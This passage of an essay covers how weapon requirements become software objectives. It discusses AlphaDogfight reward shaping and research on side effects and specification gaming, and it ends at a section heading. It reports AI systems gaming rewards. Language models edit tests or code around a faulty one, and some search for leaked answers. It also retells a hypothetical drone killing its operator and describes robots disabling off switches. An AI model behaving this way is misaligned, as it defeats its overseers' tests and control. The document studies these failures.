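Suppose a drone is flying toward a depot that the defender values at 10 units. The defender has one interceptor and can fire it while the drone is over a town or wait until the drone reaches open ground. Interception over the town succeeds with probability 0.9, and its debris injures 2 people on average. Interception over open ground succeeds with probability 0.8 and injures no one.

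The expected depot losses are 10 × 0.1 = 1 over the town and 10 × 0.2 = 2 over open ground. The expected injuries are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 over the town and 0 over open ground. The software's choice depends on how the engineers count the injuries:

| What the software minimizes | Score over the town | Score over open ground | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot losses | 1 | 2 | Town |
| Depot losses, with at most 2 expected injuries | 1 | 2 | Town |
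| Depot losses, with at most 1 expected injury | Not allowed | 2 | Open ground |
| Depot losses plus 0.5 per injury | 1.9 | 2 | Town |
| Depot losses plus 1 per injury | 2.8 | 2 | Open ground |

A limit of 2 changes nothing, because 1.8 is below it and harm under the limit is free. With a cost of c per injury, the choice flips when

> 1 + 1.8c > 2, so c > 0.56 approximately

At that price, one injury counts for about an eighteenth of the depot.

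A limit can also lead the software to pass up large reductions in injuries that would barely increase the depot loss. Suppose the defender could instead fire over a riverbank, where interception succeeds with probability 0.89 and causes 0.2 expected injuries. The depot loss would rise only from 1 to 1.1, and expected injuries would fall by eight-ninths. Software with a limit of 2 would still choose the town. A penalty of 0.07 per injury would be enough to make it choose the riverbank.

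A penalty has the opposite weakness, because a valuable enough depot can outweigh any number of injuries. If the depot is worth 100 and the penalty is 1 per injury, the town scores 11.8 and open ground scores 20. The software picks the lower score, so it chooses the town again. A limit of 1 injury would rule out the town however much the depot was worth. Engineers can use both, with a limit for harm that nobody should accept and a penalty for harm below that limit.

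Officials may find it easier to approve a limit on injuries than a penalty for each one. A limit looks like any other threshold, and testers can check it, whereas a penalty requires someone to write down how many injured people equal one destroyed depot. But omitting that figure is also a judgment, because the software then gives no weight to injuries below the limit.

A threshold elsewhere in the requirement can override even a high penalty for injuries. If the requirement says the system shall stop at least 85 percent of drones, engineers may enter this as a limit on misses, in the form Norkin describes. This rules out open ground, where the system stops 80 percent, so the software chooses the town however high the penalty per injury. The depot's defenders might have accepted 80 percent if they had been shown the injuries, but the contract already requires 85.

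The price of interceptors can also affect the choice. Two interceptors fired together over open ground would both miss only 4 percent of the time, for an expected depot loss of 0.4 and no injuries. Both figures are lower than for firing one over the town. But if each interceptor costs more than 0.6, software that counts the cost of interceptors and not injuries will fire just one, over the town.

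All these figures are simplified. A fair count would include any people injured at the depot by a drone that gets through. An average of 1.8 injuries could also come from many harmless interceptions and an occasional disaster. A commander could forbid firing over the town altogether if the software had a setting for it.

### AlphaDogfight

A learning system can find a way to score that its designers did not plan. The best-documented military example comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, held in August 2020, eight teams' AI programs flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other programs and then beat an experienced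 F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5 to 0.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest rules and Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second. A plane did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the attacker's nose. Damage per second rose steadily from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. A plane lost if its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

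Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, a talk that covered the third-place program from Aurora Flight Sciences, reduced the objective to "Enemy Health = 0". That is hard to learn from directly, because a program that begins by flying more or less at random almost never gets its opponent into the cone and so receives no signal. Both teams therefore added handmade rewards for behavior that tends to lead to a win, a practice called reward shaping. Lockheed's team published its terms in full:

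| Term | What it rewards or penalizes |
|---|---|
| Track angle | Penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent |
| Adverse angle | Penalty for being anywhere but behind the opponent's tail |
| Relative position | Reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind, penalty for letting it do the same |
| Closure | Reward for closing in from behind, penalty for letting the opponent do so |
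| Own gun | Reward for holding the opponent in the firing zone |
| Opponent's gun | Penalty for being in the opponent's firing zone |
| Altitude | Penalty for flying too low |
| Too close | Penalty for getting too near while chasing from behind |

The engineers combined these terms differently to train three policies, or sets of flying habits, and trained another network to switch among them. One policy was rewarded for taking the classic position behind the opponent's tail. The other two were "shooters", whose reward kept only the terms for track angle, the two guns and altitude. Pope and colleagues explain that the shooters learned to attack "from all sides, including head on" because nothing in their reward depended on being behind the opponent. The shooters also had no penalty for getting too close. The tail-chasing policy did, but only when it was behind the opponent, because the penalty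 was meant to prevent overshooting.

Heron's program relied on head-on attacks. It turned straight toward its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rules prevent accidents and also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade these attacks, but never fired a shot.

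Heron disclosed less about its rewards than Lockheed did. Its lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, told Tech Monitor that the final program had trained against 102 others, and that programs in the company's training league had different reward structures. So it is not certain which reward term produced the head-on attacks. But the contest score is enough to explain them, because damage increased as the planes got closer, down to 500 feet, and the rules that Lockheed's team describes included no penalty for near misses and no wreckage that a plane could hit.

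The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, knew that reward design could go wrong. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". APL trained its own programs on a series of gradually harder tasks, which can make shaping unnecessary. Doing without shaping removes mistakes in the added rewards, but it can't fix an omission in the score itself. A program trained only on the contest's damage rule would still have had an incentive to attack head-on.

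The tactic was fair, since Heron had to win under the published rules and an aircraft with no pilot on board might reasonably take risks that a human should not. DeMay and colleagues also point out that the programs had perfect information about both planes, which makes a high-speed pass much easier to time than it would be for a real pilot, who never has such information.

The simulated fights involved only two aircraft and the ground, and the programs received data only on the two fighters. With no airliners or villages in the simulation, there was no basis for calculating a penalty for endangering anyone else.

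### Safety rules in the follow-on program

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which moved the software into real aircraft. ACE's engineers began adding limits while the fights were still simulated. In February 2021 they introduced missiles and put two friendly planes against one enemy. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team*, program manager Dan Javorsek said this let them test how the software handled restrictions on firing when it might hit a friendly plane.

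ACE engineers made further changes before the software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later ran the program, said the simulations had not included rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, so the team added them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports his account. The team had good reason to add these rules, since damage to a real aircraft would have been expensive and could have killed the pilots.

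The team also limited what the learned software could do. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips", code that keeps the plane within its permitted speeds and maneuvers, helps it avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restricts the use of weapons. Johns Hopkins APL built training rules and safety protocols into the framework that connects the AI programs to the plane. These are constraints, like the limit on injuries over the town, but they are outside the reward function. If the learned program selects a dangerous turn, separate code can stop it.

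In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two planes made nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour but came no closer than 2,000 feet. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and The War Zone reports that the software never broke the training rules during the tests. Hefron would not say who won, because the results are classified.

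Separate safety code can protect an aircraft without slowing development. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the X-62A's safety trips let engineers update an AI program and fly it again within hours, because they don't have to prove each new version safe on its own. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day.

The same method could protect people on the ground, but only if the aircraft can detect them. A fighter already measures its altitude and its distance to other planes. To follow a rule against firing toward a village, it would need a map, and to follow a rule against firing at a bus, it would need a recognizer that can tell a bus from a tank, which it will sometimes get wrong. ACE shows that a defense program can add constraints quickly when its staff agree on what to prevent and have a sensor that can detect it.

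Heron later became part of Shield AI. The company's president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that its technology would let aircraft react to threats and to "civilians on the ground", but he measured its quality by its win rate, saying, "We win 99.9% of engagements".

### Newer reward design

Research since 2025 has concentrated on making these systems easier to train and compare. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, says that ACE training could take years and that the teams preparing for flight had a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. A team that wanted to add people on the ground to its program's observations would therefore have struggled to do so. The pilot built Tunnel, a simpler training environment in which engineers can easily change all three. Two newer programs are to use the lessons from ACE. DARPA's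 AI Reinforcements plans fights among several aircraft with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM uses operational F-16s as test aircraft.

In a thesis on simulated dogfights, Greco (2026) treats reward shaping as one of several design choices that researchers should test under controlled conditions, because their setups now differ so much that fair comparison is difficult. A shared benchmark could help third parties if it included them, but it could harm them if it left them out, because researchers competing on a common score have less reason to model anything outside it.

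Engineers don't have to write every term by hand. *Improving the reward function*, a Leiden University thesis chapter on simulated air combat opponents, also discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a reward from the behavior of experts. Recordings of pilots who always stay 500 feet apart might teach a program to do the same. But recordings from empty training ranges would contain no examples of pilots holding fire to avoid hitting a bus.

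The stated objectives in this newer work mostly concern threats stopped, time, interceptors used, intercept geometry and protected assets. These objectives fit the requirements from earlier stages of procurement, but that doesn't prove the requirements caused them. Academic researchers choose problems they can solve and publish, often with no military customer, and they may leave out bystanders simply to keep the mathematics manageable.

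### From specification to code in fielded weapons

There is very little public evidence about fielded weapons, and no published document seems to trace a requirement for one through its specification to the objective function in its code. Governments classify many performance figures, companies treat software as a trade secret, and Drone Dominance officials said they would not publish their scoring method. A deployed air defense system may already have no-fire zones or a debris model that outsiders have never seen, or it may rely entirely on its operators.

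AlphaDogfight comes closest to showing the connection. Officials wrote a scoring rule, and Lockheed's team says it modeled the main reward terms for its switching network on the simulator's damage calculation so that the network would learn strategies "well aligned with the scoring metric". The engineers also added their own terms, but those they published were about winning the fight and staying above the minimum altitude. This was a contest in a simulator, with no weapon to deliver and no lawyer or safety board reviewing the result, so it is weak evidence about a missile in service. But it does show how directly engineers may copy a buyer's measure of success into software when that measure decides who wins.

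## What research on reward specification shows about harms left out

The AlphaDogfight contest score didn't penalize near misses, so the winning program could disregard them. AI safety researchers have studied omissions like this for about a decade, using imaginary robots, small simulated worlds and, more recently, language models that write code. Very little of their work concerns weapons, so each result needs checking against how a weapon program runs.

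### Side effects and specification gaming

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path and going through it is slightly faster than going around it, the robot will probably break the vase. The broken vase is a side effect that the objective function neither rewards nor penalizes. Leaving something out of the objective function gives it zero weight, so the smallest gain on the task can justify any amount of damage to it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking this vase, but a room contains too many other breakable things to list.

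Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. Offices may normally get cleaner as more bleach is used, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

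A supplier that tunes its target-recognition software to the scenery of the test range is gaming the specification. If the weapon is scored only on how it handles tanks, harm to people on a bus is a side effect. The buyer has a motive to look for gaming, because gaming leaves it with a worse weapon. But the buyer may lose nothing when bystanders are harmed, so that harm can go unnoticed for much longer.

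### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known military example of specification gaming is a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London summit about a simulated drone that learned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. According to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*, Hamilton said the drone "got its points by killing that threat" and killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to attack. PolitiFact reports that, in Hamilton's account, the drone was then trained not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

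The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the summit, said in a June 2 correction that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment". The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves.

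The thought experiment about a drone that attacks its own operator shows how a designer can fix one omission and expose another. It assumes an unusual simulator, in which the drone can keep collecting points after the attack. The victim is also the person whose loss a real test team would notice first. If the drone had instead harmed passersby on its way to the missile site, it would have kept all its points, and nobody in the story would have had a reason to retrain it.

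### When a higher score makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete objective function does more harm than good. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a score based on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising that score.

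The paper's example is a website that recommends content, but the same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical weapon. Suppose the buyer cares equally about hits, range, telling buses from tanks, and a small blast. The engineers can give these four qualities any values whose squares add up to 100 or less, but the requirement lists only hits and range.

| Stage | Hits | Range | Telling buses from tanks | Small blast | Score (hits + range) | Total value |
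|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so the requirement looks good. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising while the total value falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the score and reduces the two unlisted qualities to zero.

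Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its score ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

In the table, the loss stops at 14.14 because the unlisted qualities can't go below zero. A second theorem covers worlds where they can fall much further. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value u, the set of achievable states worth at least u is compact.) Under that assumption, if at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually leaves the person below any given level of value, however low. The proof starts from the highest-scoring state at or above that level. From there the robot can still sacrifice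 some of an unlisted attribute to raise a listed one. This gives a higher score than any state at or above the level, so the highest scores belong to states below it. The result holds whichever optimization method the robot uses.

The assumption of limited resources mostly fits weapon programs. Weight used for the warhead is unavailable for the battery, and a recognizer that detects more tanks usually raises more false alarms. But where the aims of hitting targets and sparing bystanders coincide, raising the score also protects bystanders. A sharper camera helps a weapon find more tanks and avoid more buses, and avoiding buses also means fewer wasted missiles.

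The model assumes that the score leaves something out, which is true of almost any requirement. But it measures only the loss to the person who wrote the score. If the officials behind a requirement did not care about bus passengers, the model would not count the passengers' deaths as a loss. The danger to the passengers would be the same, because the optimizer reduces anything unlisted that competes for limited resources, regardless of who values it.

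The assumption that optimization never stops fits procurement least well. A supplier who has to reach a threshold and earns nothing for exceeding it has good reason to stop there. In the table, a threshold of 10 would have ended the program at its best point. There is no such stopping point in a contest that awards orders by rank, such as the Drone Dominance Program, or in a training run that continues until the score levels off.

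Harm to bystanders also has limits in practice. A drone with a half-kilogram warhead can kill only a limited number of people, and the law of war and a commander's orders may rule out the worst uses. The theorem's unlimited losses therefore describe any single weapon poorly. The pattern in the table, in which the last gains in performance harm third parties the most, is much more plausible.

Finally, the score in the model is fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the robot can keep every unlisted attribute at its starting value, though they concede that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and unknown. People can also revise the score at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes that matter most to them at that point per unit of resource. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep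 up. Drone Dominance officials revise their missions between phases, but this will help bystanders only if somebody records what happened to them in the previous phase.

### A desert requirement in a city

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that software treat its objective function as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the complete definition it is normally taken to be. A designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so it provides little evidence of what the designer wants in situations they never considered.

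Their method starts with many possible true objectives. It assumes that the designer was more likely to write a given objective if it led to good behavior in the situations used for design:

> P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior in those situations)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective, given the written one. If two true objectives would have led to the same behavior in the design situations, both remain plausible. In a new situation, the software picks the plan with the best worst-case result across the plausible objectives.

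"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test with a simulated robot that had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The map used to design its objective had no lava, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. A robot that took the objective literally could drive through the lava because the objective included no penalty for it. A robot using inverse reward design went around the lava. Even a huge penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior on the design map, so the robot could not rule out that its designers wanted lava avoided.

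Suppose officers write a requirement for an autonomous weapon with open desert in mind, where every vehicle is military. It gives 1 point for each military vehicle hit and does not mention buses. The army then uses the weapon in a city, with the same mix of traffic as on the busy road described earlier, where only 32 percent of the declared targets were military. Read literally, each shot is worth 0.32 points on average and has no downside. But the officers would have written the same requirement whether they thought hitting a bus was a minor error or a catastrophe. If hitting a civilian vehicle costs c points, the shot is worth

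> 0.32 − 0.68c

which is negative once c exceeds about half a point. Software that takes seriously the possibility that c is 10 would hold its fire or ask an operator.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a pot of gold. An enemy could exploit a weapon that hesitates whenever something looks unfamiliar, perhaps by draping its tanks in bright cloth. The robot's method also fails if the list of possible objectives contains nothing close to the true one, for instance because nobody included harm to civilians.

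The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the plausible objectives from behavior planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to work out what to be unsure about. A weapon could have a related problem if its recognizer labels a bus as a tank and passes on only the label, because the next piece of software would have no sign that the object was unfamiliar.

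Directive 3000.09 applies this idea without the mathematics by requiring new reviews when a change of operating environment takes a weapon outside its earlier approval. Drafters could make those reviews easier by recording the situations they had in mind, including the traffic. They could also write separate requirements for the desert and the city. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) supports the equivalent approach for robots. Designers found it easier to write a separate objective for each environment, and the combined result worked better than a single objective written for all of them.

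### Penalties for side effects

If designers cannot list every harm to avoid, they might instead build software that avoids changing its surroundings in general. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning systems, calls explicit lists of safety constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". Researchers have therefore tried adding a general penalty for impact on the surroundings, which requires them to decide what to measure the impact against.

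Penalizing a robot for any difference between the world and its starting state works badly, because the robot will also resist changes that people make. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot that stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The problem is worse for a missile in flight, which will come down somewhere if it stops steering.

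Comparing outcomes with what would have happened had the robot done nothing can also encourage it to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a test in which a robot earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so some penalties count an intact vase as an impact, and the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Making a fresh comparison at each step removes this incentive. Some versions of the penalty also led robots to disable their off switch. Versions that avoided this were more likely to discourage changes that people wanted.

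Another idea is to keep a robot out of positions where it could easily do damage, such as a room full of electronics when it is carrying a bucket of water. One measure of a robot's influence counts how many distinct outcomes its actions can select. Amodei and colleagues point out that this measure counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice. It would count a weapon's trigger the same way.

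A general penalty on large, irreversible changes has a more basic problem in a weapon, which exists to make such a change. The penalty would have to ignore damage to a target, such as a tank, and count damage to a bus, so the software must already be able to tell them apart. A narrower penalty, such as one on expected injuries from debris, is easier to build. But someone has to think of those injuries first, and the general penalty was supposed to remove the need to list harms in advance.

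### What fills the gaps in a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that objective functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Drafters fail to imagine some situations, and others would take too much work to write down. Some terms are useless because nobody could verify compliance, and sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question for later. Procurement requirements have gaps for all of these reasons. A drafter may leave out buses because they never thought of them, or because the test would need 2,800 civilian vehicles.

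"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot rewarded only for moving boxes, which may break a vase in its path, with a person hired to do the same job. The worker's contract pays for each box and doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase anyway because the written terms are only part of the agreement. A court might read in an implied duty not to break things. A worker who broke the vase could also lose the job or a good reputation, and would probably feel guilty.

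A defense contractor has weaker reasons than other contractors to protect third parties. The government contractor defense and the rules on combat keep many claims out of court. The contractor's reputation matters most with the military buyer, who may never learn that third parties were harmed. Engineers and managers may still act on conscience, but its strength varies from person to person, and it carries less weight when everyone assumes that safety is another department's job.

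Software that only maximizes a formula has none of these reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that against the action. They don't think engineers can write the norms in directly, because what is acceptable depends on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

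In 2018, no machine could do this well. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people consider acceptable. Tests of reward hacking show how consistently they act on that knowledge when ignoring it would earn a higher score.

### Reward hacking in language models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. One possible reason is that the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although the tasks may also have been harder. If visibility was the cause, the finding supports the Drone Dominance officials' decision to keep their scoring method secret.

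In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) put models in a position closer to that of a supplier facing a flawed acceptance test. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but the instructions also said that acceptance required passing all the tests, so a model could not pass honestly. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the model edited the tests or made its code satisfy the faulty one.

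| Model | Cheated, out of 120 runs | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The models that cheated had rarely misunderstood the task, since their reasoning identified the conflict in 97 percent of the cheating runs. Asking a model about its principles beforehand would not have helped much. GPT-5.6 declined the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti put to it, then cheated in 86 percent of its runs. A notice that a human auditor would review every change cut Kimi's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26, but made little difference to DeepSeek or Qwen.

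With one added instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. The instruction was to follow the specification when a test contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain why, and it stated that this outcome was acceptable.

Other attempts to reduce reward hacking through instructions have been less effective. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1 percent of submissions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, o3 hacked all 10 runs. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but describing the situation more fully reduced the count to 3. A general appeal to do good work may be too vague. Ozer and Nti's instruction settled a specific conflict and made failure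 an acceptable result, and their tasks were also much simpler.

Some models have improved. METR saw similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, while the two Claude models that Ozer and Nti tested in 2026 never cheated, and told the user about the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. They worked out what the instructions had left unsaid, much as the hired worker does with the vase. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 hard programming tasks after removing every copy of the answer from their environment. Claude Opus 4.8 showed essentially no cheating, but nearly all the others searched for an existing answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to a habit the models learned in training environments that leaked answers, and kept after the leak was gone. If that is right, fixing a flawed simulator may not fix a program that has already trained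 in it.

More capable reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all frontier companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made it substantially more common, and so did letting them reason for longer. On most tests, though, at least one model rarely gamed the score, so high rates aren't inevitable.

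These rates come from programming tasks and don't predict how often a weapon would misbehave. They also measure gaming, not indifference to bystanders. Drafters can probably learn most from the added instruction. A requirement could state that the limit on misidentified civilian vehicles takes priority over the detection threshold, and that a supplier who cannot meet both shall meet the limit and report the shortfall. Otherwise, the supplier has to guess which figure matters more to the buyer, and detection is more likely to be the key performance parameter (KPP).

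### Weapons that nobody trains by reward

Many weapons don't learn from rewards. A pilot flies the drone, a fixed formula assigns the interceptors, or engineers train a recognizer on labeled pictures. The reward-hacking rates don't apply directly to these weapons, and Hamilton's imaginary drone is even less relevant. The rates would matter if a contractor used a coding agent to write the weapon's software, because the agent would be trying to pass the contractor's tests. Ozer and Nti recommend checking such work against tests the agent hasn't seen.

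Side effects can also occur in systems trained without rewards. Engineers who train a recognizer on labeled pictures usually try to minimize its errors. If 1 picture in 1,000 shows a bus, a recognizer that misidentifies every bus can still be 99.9 percent accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies even more widely, because it requires only a process that keeps raising an incomplete score. A company can do this without learning software by comparing designs and keeping whichever ranks higher. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research on a similar problem in people's jobs, by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied work in which an employer can measure only some tasks. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary,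 even though test scores are easy to measure.

Unlike the robot in the model, an engineer can picture the bus, call the program office to ask what the officers meant, or refuse to remove the screen on which a pilot confirms each target. This offers real protection, but a competition scored only on hits may still favor rivals who never thought of including the screen, even if nobody has decided that bystanders don't matter.

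Following Holmström and Milgrom, a buyer that cannot measure harm to bystanders could tie rewards less closely to measured performance, for example by ordering the same number of each drone that passes a fixed standard. Companies would then have less reason to remove a safeguard for a slightly higher score, but also less reason to improve the drone's range.

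## Euphemism and omission in defense language

An engineer who pictures the passengers on a bus may try to protect them even if the contract never mentions them. Critics have long argued that official language makes such people harder to picture. They usually mean euphemism, the use of a mild word in place of a harsh one. A plainly worded requirement can also leave the passengers out.

### From Orwell to Suchman

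In *Politics and the English Language*, Orwell (1946) attacked the belief that nobody can deliberately improve a language. His best-known example is "pacification", the official word for bombing villages, driving out the inhabitants and machine-gunning their cattle. Orwell wrote that officials need such words to "name things without calling up mental pictures of them". He mostly recommended plainer words and the active voice.

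Carol Cohn also objected to euphemism in defense language, but came to doubt that translating it into plain words was enough. In 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, then spent a year among the analysts at a university center. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes likeable, decent men who talked calmly of "surgically clean" strikes on missile silos. Government estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Cohn had planned to keep the reality in mind by mentally translating the analysts' words, but she found that she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

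Cohn concluded that more vivid words would not have helped much, because the theory itself was about weapons. Her main example comes from an article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer about a world where each missile carries one warhead. An attacker needs roughly two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side fires them all. It destroys about 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed," Krauthammer wrote. That is correct as a count of missiles, but a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country, while the attacker's is untouched. Cohn argued that this happens because the language takes weapons, not people, as its reference point.

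Krauthammer counted missiles for a humane reason: to show that neither side would gain by attacking. Cohn's objection still holds, because a person who reasons only from that count cannot account for the people killed. The standard formula for assigning interceptors has the same limitation when it includes a value for a depot but none for the town under the debris.

Cohn also compared two accounts of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In one, a novelist describes black, hairless figures screaming in the dust. In the other, a general discusses how to keep communications working in a "nuclear environment". Cohn argued that the experts' language can express only the viewpoint of the people who use the weapons. Officers write requirements from a similar viewpoint because they write them for their own force.

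Late in the essay, Cohn suggests that strategic language may be mostly a gloss on decisions that officials make for other reasons. If so, reforming the language would change little. This doubt applies less to a requirement, because a supplier must meet the written figure whatever the motives behind it. IGCC (2025), the University of California institute whose 1987 conference produced a version of the essay, credits Cohn with questioning the experts' claims to rationality.

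Cohn drew on the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, whose book *The Body in Pain* (1985) argues that injuring people is the central activity of war, but that descriptions of war repeatedly obscure this. Writers may omit the injuries or redescribe them as a cost or by-product of something else. Scarry also noticed that writers transfer the vocabulary of wounded bodies to equipment. Procurement staff do this routinely when they discuss the "survivability" of a drone with nobody on board.

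Most people feel bad when they violate their own standards, but the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that they can avoid the feeling through what he called moral disengagement. He listed eight methods, including euphemistic labeling, blaming superiors, dehumanizing victims and ignoring the consequences. Euphemistic labeling may not be the most powerful. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* compared how people reason about several bullying scenarios. Moral justification was much higher when the victim was mean than in the other scenarios (standardized differences of 0.70 to 0.74), while euphemistic labeling barely varied (0.10 to 0.21). However, bullying is very different from procurement, and the experiment measured people's own excuses rather than their response to official wording.

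In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with technology, examines the word "accuracy", which few people would call a euphemism. A missile is accurate if it hits the target its crew designated. Suchman argues that officials treat this accuracy as if it also showed that the target was legitimate. But better guidance only makes the missile more likely to hit the designated target, whether or not that target is legitimate.

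Suchman connects this with a distinction that critics of missile defense made in the 1980s. Engineers can verify that a system meets its specification without knowing whether the specification is valid for the world where the system will operate. The recognizer on the busy road would pass verification, even though most of the targets it declares are civilian.

Suchman's main case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. In the founding memo, the Pentagon asked for "actionable intelligence and insights at speed" and for software to automate "object detection, classification, and alerts". Neither phrase specifies what makes an object a lawful target. Suchman's argument is strongest when the military identifies people by their behavior or their contacts, because the category itself is in doubt. With tanks, the category is clear, and better recognition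 prevents some attacks on the wrong object.

### Four devices in official wording

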